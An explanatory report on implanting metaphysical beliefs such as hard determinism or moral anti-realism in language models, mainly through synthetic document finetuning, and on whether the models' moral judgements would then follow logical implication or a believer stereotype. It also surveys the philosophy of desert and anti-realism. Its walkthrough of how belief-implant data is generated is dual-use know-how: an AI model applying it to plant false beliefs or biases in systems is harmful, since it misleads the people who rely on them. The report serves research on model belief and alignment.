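# Logical implication or social stereotype: how moral judgements change when a language model is given a metaphysical belief

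## The question and how a belief is implanted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about the world from the text developers train them on. Developers can then train a model further so that it treats a chosen claim as true, even when the claim is false. Researchers have mostly tried this with claims about news events, cooking and physics. The same methods could in principle implant a metaphysical claim that bears on ethics, such as the claim that nobody has free will or that there are no moral facts. If a model's moral judgements changed after it accepted such a claim, the change might reflect what the claim implies, or what the people who make the claim tend to be like.

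Suppose a model is trained to accept hard determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every act and that nobody therefore has the free will that moral responsibility requires. Before the training, it blamed a man heavily for stealing a bicycle, favoured a top income tax rate of 40% and spoke warmly of spending Sunday morning at church. Someone now asks it about all three again.

In one outcome, the model now answers that the thief does not deserve to suffer for what he did, though he should return the bicycle and a court may still have reason to deter others. It still gives a tax rate of 40% and describes churchgoing as warmly as before. This is entailment-tracking, in which moral judgements change when, and only when, the implanted belief and the model's other beliefs together give a reason for the change. In another outcome, the model's blame for the thief falls by the same amount, but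 its tax rate rises to 60% and it describes churchgoing as a habit of people who have not thought very hard. Hard determinism gives no reason to think less of churchgoing, but if the people who defend it in print are mostly secular and left of centre, the model's answers have moved towards their views. This is stereotype-tracking, in which moral and other judgements move towards those of the typical holder of the belief, whether or not the belief supports them.

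The thief question can't separate the two patterns, because both lower the blame. Only the other two questions can, and the answer on tax can be ambiguous. Someone who thinks high earners deserve their pay because they freely chose to work hard loses that argument on accepting hard determinism, and may therefore come to favour higher taxes. So a shift on tax suggests a stereotype only if the model's other beliefs don't provide such a reason. The model may also recite hard determinism when asked about free will but blame the thief exactly as before.

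### The two beliefs

Determinism leads to a milder view of the thief only when combined with a further claim, a bridge premise, such as "people deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise". *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) presents the usual worry in terms of predestination, as the problem of how anyone can answer for acts that depend on "data initialised at the dawn of time". But it defends a deterministic account on which people remain responsible for what they do, and on which it even makes sense to punish a criminal purely as retribution. Hard determinism bears so directly on blame because it already contains a bridge premise of this kind.

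Moral anti-realism is the family of views that deny that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or feels. It is a second-order claim, about what morality is, whereas "The thief did wrong" is a first-order judgement, about what is right, wrong or blameworthy. A person can deny that moral facts exist and still sincerely condemn theft. The inference from anti-realism to a changed verdict on the thief is therefore less direct than the inference from hard determinism, and philosophers disagree about whether anti-realism supports such a change at all.

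The stereotype explanation relies on a model's persona, which is the kind of speaker that its answers imply, with that speaker's typical opinions and manner. Models learn to write by predicting text from a very large number of human authors, and an author's opinion on one subject often predicts their opinions on others. A model that sounds like a certain kind of philosophy lecturer on free will might therefore also sound like that lecturer when asked about tax.

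### Synthetic document finetuning

A belief implant is a change to a model, usually by further training, meant to make it treat a chosen claim as true. The main method is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on many machine-generated documents written as if the claim were true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure, which builds on earlier work, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They use "belief" loosely, to mean behaviour that fits a claim across a wide range of contexts, and leave open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Outside experiments, Anthropic reports that it aligns its model Claude partly through SDF, using documents in line with the constitution it has written for Claude.

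Implanting a belief starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. Wang and colleagues call this a universe context. One of their test claims is that cakes should be baked at 450°F, not 350°F. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single sentence stating the claim is not enough. For example, a sentence saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law leaves open whether the year would be longer or something would keep it the same. To make the claim coherent, the description therefore also includes background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences.

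A language model then reduces the description to key facts. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it, turns each kind into specific ideas, writes several documents per idea, and criticises and revises every draft. For hard determinism, the output might include a textbook chapter, a magazine profile of a neuroscientist, a marking guide for a philosophy exam and a podcast transcript. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the implanted belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not been given the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly, which suggests that much of the original gain came from making the documents agree with the claim.

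The model then learns to predict the documents word by word, as it did with web pages and books in its original training (pretraining), with no user and no questions. Wang and colleagues mostly used 40,000 documents and the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a short tag in front of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and the tag, the model brought up the implanted claim too readily on unrelated questions. The safety organisation Apollo Research, in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describes dropping the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, so that the model would bring up the claim more readily. For the thief, the tax rate and the church, keeping both seems better, since a model that mentions determinism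 in every answer would tell us little about how it judges income tax.

Last, the researchers test whether the model has adopted the claim. Wang and colleagues write a second universe context, which describes the true state of affairs, and generate questions from the two contexts. Some questions are multiple choice, and others are open questions whose answers another model grades. In the hardest test, the trained model is shown both descriptions and has to choose which is more likely to be true. Results can differ between tests. After training on documents about cubic gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem but rejected it when shown the two descriptions together. Slocum and colleagues also measure belief depth, meaning how far a model uses an implanted claim in related reasoning, keeps it under challenge and represents it internally like ordinary knowledge.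 Questions about thieves and taxes would come only after checks like these.

Two features of the recipe could spoil an experiment on hard determinism. First, the universe context normally spells out consequences. If the documents describe courts that have given up on retribution, the model can learn the milder verdict on the thief from them, and researchers can't tell whether it would have drawn that conclusion itself. Second, the documents contain incidental details that nobody requested. Apollo's researchers found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times across their synthetic data. A repeated name is harmless enough, but a model that writes thousands of documents about hard determinism could just as easily give every determinist the same job, politics and lack of religion, and training on those documents would mean training on the stereotype. Apollo's remedy was to list what the documents must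 not contain. An experiment on hard determinism would need such a list for moral consequences and for the traits of believers.

### Other ways to implant a belief

A developer can also train a model on chat answers in which it speaks as a believer. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or being lovable. They trained ten open models on short first-person reactions to everyday events, then gave them a questionnaire on matters the training didn't cover, such as how they cope with trouble and explain events. The models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

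Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four formats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift on untrained topics was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the reported thoughts of a man called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2, about half the largest shift, when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Two other models showed the same order. These beliefs were about the self, and a metaphysical claim may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to avoid chat training when testing the effect of a claim's content, because chat training acts on the persona from the start.

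The abstract of *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar gap with political material. Training on liberal or conservative conversations affected a model's behaviour in a separate task that measured gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its attitude on directly related questions but not its behaviour in other tasks. The two sets of training data differed in topic as well as format, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

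The easiest way to implant a belief is to put the claim in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. The prompted model did use the claim in related tasks, but it often gave the claim up when another model argued against it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when Qwen3-8B goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cites the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. Training it on synthetic documents about ten thousand other facts, each document preceded by its own fact, raised this to 86% on facts it had never seen in training. The trained model still gave up the fact under pushback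 more easily than a model trained with ordinary SDF. A model without this training, given hard determinism in its prompt, would probably reason about the thief as if nobody had free will. That would be decent evidence of what the model takes the claim to imply, but much weaker evidence of how it would judge if it believed the claim.

Researchers can also edit a model's weights directly, so that the stored answer to "the best temperature for baking a cake" changes from 350°F to 450°F. Each edit handles one short sentence. When Slocum and colleagues split a whole universe context into such sentences and applied the edits, the method did poorly across their tests. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2025) applies editing to moral judgements, mainly in the old and small model GPT2-XL, so that cheating on an exam is judged to show "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". These edits can't show whether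 a model would reach a moral conclusion from a metaphysical premise, because they insert the moral conclusion directly.

### Why a metaphysical claim is different

Every claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted could be checked, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane, or that gravity follows an inverse cube law. No record or measurement would settle whether hard determinism is true. Physics can provide evidence about whether earlier causes fix every event, but not about whether people could still be responsible if they do.

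This makes the documents harder to write. Unlike a document about cakes, a document that assumes hard determinism has few distinctive facts to report, so it will mostly have to show people accepting the view, such as a lecturer who treats it as settled or a survey that finds agreement among experts. An SDF corpus for a metaphysical claim is therefore likely to be full of believers, even though the experimenter was trying to keep them out.

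The tests also need changing, because there is no agreed true version to compare with the false one, and the untrained model does not confidently reject the claim. Its training data includes arguments on both sides. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), which has several AI agents argue over contested questions, gives examples of what comes up on free will. These include a definition of freedom as responsiveness to reasons without outside compulsion, and the experiments associated with the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet in which people vetoed an action after their brain had begun to prepare it. It is unclear whether exposure to such arguments makes a belief easier or harder to implant. Slocum and colleagues found that implants fail most often when a claim contradicts basic knowledge of the world, which hard determinism does not. But a model that can produce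 good objections may lose the belief when it reasons about the claim.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have implanted hard determinism or moral anti-realism in a language model and then checked its judgements for both patterns. The closest study is *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, which uses the pipeline of Slocum and colleagues to implant in a model the belief that AI systems are moral persons. The evidence on how a determinist model would judge the thief therefore comes from experiments with other beliefs.

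## What hard determinism and moral anti-realism imply for moral judgement

Whether a model's moral judgements follow from an implanted belief depends on what that belief implies, and philosophers disagree about how much hard determinism and moral anti-realism imply. Hard determinism clearly changes some judgements about what people deserve, but moral anti-realism may not change any first-order judgements, meaning judgements about what is right or wrong.

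### Hume's gap

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and suddenly move to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Later philosophers usually conclude that factual premises alone never entail a moral conclusion. "He took the bicycle without asking" doesn't entail "He did wrong" without a bridge premise such as "Taking things without asking is wrong".

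The logician Arthur Prior pointed out a trick exception in 1960: any factual statement entails "either this statement is true or you ought to do such-and-such", which contains an "ought" but gives no guidance about what to do. "Ought implies can" is a more serious exception. If that principle is true just because of what "ought" means, then the fact that someone can't do something entails that they have no obligation to do it.

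Determinism alone falls on the factual side of Hume's gap, while hard determinism comes with a bridge premise built in.

### The argument from determinism to less blame

The philosopher Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic about free will, calls the kind of responsibility in dispute basic desert. A wrongdoer deserves blame in this sense just because he did the act knowing it was wrong, whatever good or harm the blame does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) isolates the idea with a thought experiment in which an all-knowing judge decides how to treat people after death, when rewards and punishments can no longer improve or deter anyone. If the judge would still have a reason to treat the bicycle thief worse than an honest man, that reason is basic desert.

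The argument against it runs as follows.

1. The distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything that anyone does (determinism).
2. Nobody has any control over the distant past or the laws of nature.
3. So factors beyond the thief's control fixed his decision to take the bicycle.
4. Nobody deserves blame, in the basic sense, for an act that factors beyond their control fixed (bridge premise).
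5. So the thief doesn't deserve blame in the basic sense.
6. If someone doesn't deserve blame, only the good that blaming does can justify it (a further bridge premise).
7. So any part of our blame for the thief that rested on desert alone should go.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. A hard determinist accepts it by definition, whereas someone who believes only in determinism can reject it and go on blaming. Step 6 gets less attention, but it determines how much blame should decrease. If a model blamed the thief mainly to discourage other thieves, rather than because the thief deserved it, giving up the idea of desert should barely reduce its blame.

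Philosophers defend two versions of step 4. In the first, people deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, and in the second, only if they were the ultimate source of the act. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced examples in 1969 that count against the first version. In one, Jones steals some pears while Black secretly watches, ready to force him to steal if he shows any sign of holding back. Jones shows none, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided stealing, yet he seems as much to blame as if Black hadn't been there.

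Pereboom accepts examples of this kind and relies on the version about sources, according to *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism* calls this somewhat unusual for someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility. A hard determinist can use either version for the bicycle thief, but the choice would matter for a model asked about Jones.

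Pereboom's main argument for the bridge premise uses a series of four cases in which a man called Plum kills a man called White. In one case, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which leads him to decide to kill White, as they intended. Plum isn't acting on an irresistible urge, and he can generally adjust his behaviour to moral reasons. Most people hesitate to say that he deserves blame. In the last case, Plum's selfish reasoning has ordinary natural causes. Pereboom argues that the cases don't differ in any way that affects whether Plum deserves blame, so if he doesn't deserve it in the programmed case, he doesn't deserve it in the ordinary one.

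Few philosophers now defend hard determinism, largely because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics casts doubt on universal determinism. Pereboom defends a successor, hard incompatibilism, the view that people lack basic desert whether or not determinism is true. If a chance event in the thief's brain tipped him towards stealing, he had no more control over that event than over the distant past. The two views agree about blame, so Pereboom's account of what remains without basic desert is a fair guide to what a hard determinist should think.

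### What Pereboom keeps

In Pereboom's view, much of ordinary morality remains. In his book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021), he describes blame as moral protest, which aims to reform the wrongdoer and repair relationships. According to *Obligation and Responsibility* (Pereboom, 2024), a review of a book by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, a protester must have good grounds for thinking that the other person did something immoral, and must be morally justified in protesting. The aim can't be to hurt the wrongdoer because he deserves it. So the owner of the bicycle can still confront the thief, ask him why he did it and demand an apology.

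Resentment and indignation are harder to justify, because they imply that the thief deserves to suffer. Pereboom would replace them with disappointment, sorrow and resolve, and would replace guilt with sorrow at having done wrong and a determination to change.

Society can also still protect itself. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021) reports Pereboom's view that someone can wrongly pose a threat without being morally responsible for it, and that others often have a right to defend themselves against such threats. Pereboom and others extend this to crime by analogy with quarantine. They argue that a state may confine a dangerous offender on the same grounds as a blameless carrier of a dangerous disease, though no more harshly than safety requires.

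Deterrence doesn't need desert either, but a well-known problem is that a pure deterrence theory would allow punishing an innocent person, or punishing a guilty one very harshly, if that prevented enough crime. Desert gives a reason to punish but also limits how much, and hard determinism removes both the reason and the limit. A man who steals bicycles every week might therefore be confined longer to protect the public than he would have been as deserved punishment. Hard determinism implies less basic-desert blame, but it doesn't necessarily imply a shorter sentence.

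The thief also still owes the owner a bicycle. Caruso and Pereboom explain in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that civil liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, can be based on the victim's rights and on the fact that the other person's conduct caused the loss.

### Praise falls too, and for everyone

The argument applies to good acts as well as bad ones. If factors beyond our control fix what we do, a woman who pulls a child out of a river no more deserves praise than the thief deserves blame. Caruso and Pereboom quote Albert Einstein, who rejected free will in a 1929 interview and concluded, "I claim credit for nothing." They add that a sceptic can still call Einstein an exceptionally original thinker, because that describes him without saying that he deserves anything for it. A sceptic can also be thankful to the woman and happy about what she did, just as one can be thankful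 to a small child for a kindness. Giving her a medal could also be justified if medals encourage others to attempt rescues.

The argument also applies equally to every wrongdoer. The bicycle thief, a banker who hid money from the tax office and a politician who took bribes all acted from causes that go back before their birth. So did a judge who handed down a vengeful sentence, which means that a determinist who is outraged at vengeful judges has misapplied the view. An ordinary excuse such as "he was starving", by contrast, excuses one thief and not another. If a model judged the thief leniently but still expressed fury at the banker, hard determinism would not account for the difference, though sympathy for the poor might.

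A model that rejects desert for everyone need not change every answer by the same amount. If it had blamed the banker mostly on grounds of desert and the thief mostly on grounds of deterrence, its blame for the banker should fall further. It may also properly treat the two men differently if one is more dangerous, or if a penalty would more easily deter others like him, even though neither deserves to suffer.

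### How compatibilists and Strawson block the argument

Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. They accept that earlier causes fixed the thief's decision but deny step 4, that he therefore deserves no blame. On a typical compatibilist view, he deserves blame if he understood what he was doing, could respond to reasons against it and acted without compulsion. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* is compatibilist and defends even retributive punishment in a determined world.

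Compatibilists have two answers to the story of Plum. Some say he is to blame even when neuroscientists programmed him, provided he meets the usual conditions. This is consistent, but many people find it hard to believe. Others look for a relevant difference between programming and ordinary causes, such as the programmers' intention to produce the result. Sceptics then invent a new case without that difference. The exchange has gone on for decades, and a reasonable reader could take either side.

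P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, objects differently. He starts with what he calls reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which are responses to the goodwill or ill will that people show us. If a man treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I resent him only in the second case.

Strawson then asks what makes us give up resentment in ordinary life. Sometimes we learn that the person who hurt us didn't know what he was doing, or that somebody pushed him. We stop resenting the injury but still treat him as a responsible person. In other cases we learn that he is a small child or severely deluded, and we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. Determinism supports neither response, because it doesn't imply that everyone who causes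 an injury does so in ignorance or that everyone is deluded, and not everyone can be abnormal. When we excuse people, the reason is never that determinism is true of their behaviour. Strawson concludes that the bridge premise isn't part of our practice of blaming.

One could reply that if determinism is true, perhaps we should take the objective attitude towards everyone. Strawson doubts that human beings could do this all the time, because our commitment to ordinary relationships goes too deep. He also argues that if we did have a choice, it would be rational to decide by weighing what human life would gain and lose, and that the truth of determinism would have no bearing on that decision.

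The claim about human capacities doesn't obviously carry over to a language model. A model trained on human writing may well talk as if it had resentments, but it may also be able to stop. The claim about gains and losses does carry over, since it concerns human life rather than the nature of the judge. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* suggests that attributing the argument about capacities to Strawson is a common but poor reading of him. The work takes his central conclusion to be that no general thesis, including determinism, could give us a reason to abandon these attitudes.

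Pereboom and other sceptics mostly answer that Strawson offers too stark a choice. They think we can drop resentment and keep love, thankfulness and sorrow, because these don't imply that anyone deserves to suffer. Someone betrayed by their closest friend may be unable to avoid a flash of anger, but they can still refuse, on reflection, to treat it as a reason to hurt the friend.

If researchers implanted determinism alone in a model with compatibilist or Strawsonian views, its judgements of blame shouldn't change. If they implanted hard determinism, which includes the bridge premise, the new belief would contradict the model's old ones. What the model should then conclude depends on which belief it gives up.

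### Whether wrongness goes too

So far we have denied only that the thief deserves blame in the basic sense, and one can still say that he did wrong. Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will, doubts that one can consistently deny moral responsibility and still call an act wrong. He describes a philosopher who denied moral responsibility in print and then, when somebody stole his books, called it a "shoddy thing to do". Sceptics about moral responsibility reply that an act can be bad even if the person who did it isn't to blame, as when brain disease leads someone to kill.

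Haji has the most careful argument that wrongness goes as well. His paper *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* (2021) starts from two principles. One is "ought implies can", meaning that if you ought to do something, you can do it. The other is that an act is wrong exactly when you ought to refrain from it. If O stands for "ought", W for "wrong" and C for "can", the principles combine like this:

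- W(A) ↔ O(not-A): stealing is wrong for the thief exactly when he ought to refrain from stealing.
- O(not-A) → C(not-A): if he ought to refrain, he can refrain.
- So W(A) → C(not-A): stealing is wrong for him only if he can refrain.

If determinism is true and nobody can do anything other than what they do, the thief couldn't have refrained from stealing. His theft therefore wasn't wrong, and neither was anything else anyone has ever done.

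Haji wants the stronger conclusion that nobody has any obligations at all, but these steps don't establish it. An honest passer-by who leaves the bicycle alone is able to leave it alone, so "ought implies can" allows that she ought to. To rule out her obligation, Haji also needs the principle that if you ought to do something, you can refrain from doing it. He argues by symmetry that because wrong acts have to be avoidable, obligatory ones should be too. Pereboom calls the principle controversial and notes that Haji debates it with the philosopher Nadine Elzein. Without it, the odd result is that people in a determined world would have only the obligations they in fact fulfil.

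Haji's view doesn't imply that stealing is fine, because he argues that permission, like obligation, requires alternatives, which a determined world lacks. The theft would fall outside the moral categories, as a branch landing on a car does. A model that inferred from hard determinism that "the thief was entitled to take it" would be mistaken on both Haji's view and Pereboom's.

The argument also gives a second reason to blame people less. If people are to blame only for acts that are wrong, and nothing is wrong, then nobody is to blame. Some philosophers hold instead that people are to blame for doing what they believe to be wrong. Haji replies that in a determined world these beliefs would be false, and that people who understood this would no longer hold them. He also challenges the parts of morality that Pereboom hopes to keep. Punishing thieves to deter theft is justified only if punishing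 them is permissible, and quarantine depends on similar moral assumptions. If nothing is permissible, the justifications for deterrence and quarantine fail along with the justification for retribution.

Pereboom grants that the argument has "considerable force". He answers that "wrong" and "ought" have other senses, which don't depend on whether the person could have done otherwise. Evading taxes would still be legally wrong in a determined world, and it would plausibly still be wrong in some sense for a psychopathic killer to murder people, even if he couldn't do otherwise. There is also an "ought" that evaluates and recommends. To tell the thief in this sense that he ought not to steal is to say that stealing is bad and to urge him not to do it again. This makes sense as long as, for all anyone knows, he may stop stealing, and hearing the recommendation may help change him.

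Other sceptics, such as Bruce Waller, deny that "ought implies can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several experiments in which ordinary people said that someone had an obligation he could not meet, but were much more reluctant to blame him.

Another answer, which Haji considers the most promising, is compatibilist. "He could have done otherwise" may mean that he would have done otherwise if the past or the laws of nature had been slightly different. Pereboom supports this with an example. Mario, who speaks Italian and English, orders in English at an Italian restaurant, although the waiter is Italian and the menu is in both languages. "You could have ordered in Italian!" seems true, and no one would take it back on learning that determinism is true. In this weaker sense of "can", the thief could have left the bicycle alone, so his theft can be wrong.

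Haji's position has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1998 book for the view that judgements of good and bad are compatible with determinism. Pereboom reports in his review of Haji's 2012 book, *Reason's Debt to Freedom*, that Haji by then thought intrinsic value, gratitude and forgiveness also need alternatives, though Haji left open whether the strong or the weak meaning of "can" was right. In his 2023 book, Haji argues against the weak meaning.

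Haji's argument is logically valid, apart from the disputed step about the honest passer-by. But it assumes both "ought implies can" and the strong meaning of "can", and hard determinism doesn't require either. A hard determinist who thinks blame depends on being the source of one's acts can still consistently call theft wrong.

### Three kinds of moral anti-realism

Moral anti-realism is harder to define because anti-realists agree only on what they reject. They give very different accounts of what people are doing when they say that stealing is wrong.

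Error theorists hold that people use moral statements to report objective facts, but that no such facts exist. J. L. Mackie set out the view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He argued that societies' moral disagreements are better explained by their different ways of life than by some societies perceiving moral facts poorly. He also argued that objective values would be very strange, since just knowing one would have to give a person a reason to act. On this view, "The thief did wrong" is never true, just as "She is a witch" is never true even when the speaker believes in witches.

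Expressivists hold that moral statements mainly express attitudes. Someone who says "Stealing is wrong" is expressing disapproval of stealing, or a commitment against it, so the statement is not a failed attempt to report a fact. Relativists hold that moral statements can be true, but only relative to the standards of a society or a person. "The thief did wrong" is true by the standards of nearly every society, but might be false by the standards of a community without private property.

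If an implant states only that "there are no objective moral facts", a model could adopt any of these views, and the verdict on the thief depends on which one it adopts. An expressivist or a relativist can still sincerely say that he did wrong. This is harder for an error theorist, who believes that all such claims are false.

### Why first-order judgements may survive

Mackie thought that even an error theorist could keep their moral views. He held that first-order and second-order questions are independent, so answering one kind does not settle the other. A person could have strong, conventional moral opinions while regarding them as attitudes and policies they happen to share with others. Mackie himself argues for a substantive morality later in his book.

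Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, found this unsatisfying. He argued in a 1985 essay that if moral words contain a mistake, Mackie should have wanted to replace them with words that don't. Mackie kept using the old words without trouble, which suggests to Blackburn that they contained no mistake in the first place. Blackburn's own project, quasi-realism, is to show that expressivists are entitled to everything that ordinary moral talk seems to require. A sentence such as "Stealing would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" is a hard case because it sounds like a claim about objective facts. Blackburn reads it as a further moral attitude, in which the speaker disapproves of stealing in all circumstances, including those in which everyone approves of it. If he is right, accepting anti-realism doesn't require giving up any first-order judgement, even the judgement that some things are wrong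 whatever anyone thinks.

Ronald Dworkin attacked the distinction between first-order and second-order questions in "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It" (1996) and *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). When someone says it isn't objectively true that stealing is wrong, Dworkin asks what "objectively" adds. If it adds that stealing would be wrong even if people approved of it, that is a moral claim, and so is its denial. If it means something else, Dworkin can't see what that would be. He also used Hume's gap against the sceptic. A purely factual claim about what the universe contains can't show that any moral judgement is false, so if anti-realism does show this, it is a moral claim and the sceptic needs moral arguments for it.

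Dworkin's objection is strongest against error theory. Denying that stealing is wrong sounds like saying that it is permissible, which is also a moral claim. Error theorists can answer that they reject that claim too. Jonas Olson, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), argues that "not wrong" suggests "permissible" in conversation but doesn't entail it. This seems right if "permissible" means that some moral standard allows the act. It is less convincing if the word means only that no moral standard forbids the act, because on error theory none does. Even then, stealing and imprisoning thieves for life would both be permissible in this empty sense, so the result wouldn't favour either thieves or those who punish them.

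Informal evidence suggests that anti-realists reason about ordinary moral questions much as realists do. Armstrong (2019), in *To first order, moral realism and moral anti-realism are the same thing*, writes as an anti-realist who still expects to learn something when he studies a new moral topic, and who expects arguments about political justice to change what he values. The realists he knows would reject their own method of improving morality if it led to an obviously terrible conclusion. His evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey. He does think realists tend to expect moral inquiry to converge eventually on something far from present opinion, while anti-realists tend to expect only a few more revisions. If so, accepting anti-realism might change a judgement about how far to trust centuries of future moral reflection without changing the verdict on the thief.

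### What error theorists do next

An error theorist who agrees with Blackburn's complaint has to decide what to do about moral talk, and error theorists give three main answers.

Abolitionists want to stop using moral language. Richard Garner, for example, argues that it makes disputes more bitter and helps people justify cruelty. Conservationists such as Olson would keep moral talk and even moral belief in everyday life, and remember error theory only when doing philosophy. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), proposes that we go on saying that stealing is wrong without believing it, as a useful fiction that strengthens self-control. Some error theorists would keep the moral words but change their meaning so that they only express attitudes, which would bring these theorists close to Blackburn's view.

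None of these follows from error theory alone, because each also depends on a view about what moral talk does for people and what is worth having. A model given a belief in error theory could therefore refuse to call the thief's act wrong, or call it wrong exactly as before, and either response could be consistent with that belief.

J Thomas Moros, a commenter on Armstrong's post, gives an example of abolition in practice. He urges his friends to stop using moral language, and says that it makes no sense to be angry at people for not behaving according to your moral intuitions, except as a way to change their behaviour. He still has preferences about how others act. In a well-known dilemma, he prefers a tiny discomfort for a vast number of people to the torture of one person, because he expects to be happier with that outcome. His objection to anger assumes that anger is reasonable only if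 someone has broken an objective standard, a premise that other anti-realists reject.

Tolerance may be a good idea, but it does not follow from relativism without a further moral premise. The inference from relativism to tolerance is probably the most popular one drawn from anti-realism. It holds that if no society's morality is objectively correct, nobody should impose their own on others. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that this assumes a rule against interference that applies to every society, although relativists deny that any moral rule does. The argument therefore gives a relativist whose own society values interference no reason to stop interfering.

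### What follows from each belief

The tables below sort possible changes in a model's answers. A change is marked "Implied" if it follows from the belief alone. Hard determinism here includes the claim that people whose actions are determined lack basic desert.

Hard determinism:

| Possible change | Status | Bridge premise |
|---|---|---|
| The thief doesn't deserve blame in the basic sense | Implied | None |
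| The rescuer doesn't deserve praise in the basic sense | Implied | None |
| Desert alone can't justify punishing anyone | Implied | None |
| The thief should get less blame overall | With a bridge premise | Part of the blame rested on desert, and nothing else justifies that part |
| The thief should get a shorter sentence | With a bridge premise | Desert was the reason for the extra time, and protection and deterrence don't require it |
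| The thief did nothing wrong | With a bridge premise | "Ought implies can", with the past and the laws of nature held fixed |
| High earners should pay more tax | With a bridge premise | Unequal pay is fair only if people deserve it |
| The thief may keep the bicycle | Not implied | |
| Dangerous offenders should go free | Not implied | |
| The thief deserves less blame than the banker | Not implied | |
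| Churchgoing is foolish | Not implied | |

Moral anti-realism:

| Possible change | Status | Bridge premise |
|---|---|---|
| No moral claim is true independently of what anyone thinks or feels | Implied (second-order) | None |
| "The thief did wrong" is not true | With a bridge premise | Moral statements try to report objective facts (error theory) |
| We should stop using moral words | With a bridge premise | Error theory, and we should drop talk that rests on a mistake |
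| We should tolerate what other societies do | With a bridge premise | It is wrong to impose standards that aren't objectively correct |
| It makes no sense to be angry with the thief | With a bridge premise | Anger is reasonable only if someone broke an objective standard |
| The thief deserves a milder punishment | Not implied | |
| Other people's suffering matters less to us | Not implied | |
| High earners should pay more tax | Not implied | |

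Many entries are conditional because what either belief implies for a model depends on what else the model believes. A compatibilist model that comes to accept determinism should go on blaming the thief, while a model that already held the bridge premise should stop thinking that he deserves blame. Researchers would have to find out which bridge premises a model accepts before implanting either belief.

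A further complication is that anti-realism need not change first-order moral judgements. A model that treats moral words as expressions of attitude could fully understand and accept that there are no moral facts, yet repeat its old verdict on the thief word for word. It would be following what the belief entails, but its answers about the thief would look the same as those of a model that had never taken the belief in.

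## What people who hold these beliefs also tend to think and do

People who doubt free will tend to differ from others in religion, politics and attitudes to crime. Some of these differences may follow from the doubt itself, as giving up basic desert follows from hard determinism. Others may only reflect who the doubters are and whom they spend time with. Surveys show which opinions go together. The nearest human counterpart to a belief implant is an experiment in which researchers give people arguments against free will, or remind them of moral facts, and then measure what else changes.

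### Free will, politics and punishment

Surveys usually report a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If r is 0.2, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on one question score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations above the mean on the other. If r is 0, a person's answer to one question does not help predict their answer to the other.

Carey and Paulhus (2013) ran three studies with online questionnaires in *Worldview Implications of Believing in Free Will and/or Determinism*. According to the Center for Mind and Culture's *Belief in free will correlates with conservatism*, people who believed more strongly in free will scored higher on authoritarianism, religiosity and belief in a just world (the idea that people generally get what they deserve). They also put more weight on the moral values that conservatives tend to stress. Carey and Paulhus suggest that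 conservatives care a great deal about personal responsibility and think it requires free will.

Carey and Paulhus measured belief in free will and belief in determinism separately, because a person can hold both, as compatibilists do. A hard determinist would score high on the determinism scale and low on the free will scale, so neither scale alone describes hard determinists. People who believed more strongly in scientific determinism, roughly the view that biology and upbringing fix what people do, tended to have more respect for authority. Respect for authority is a conservative value, so determinists can't be assumed to be secular liberals.

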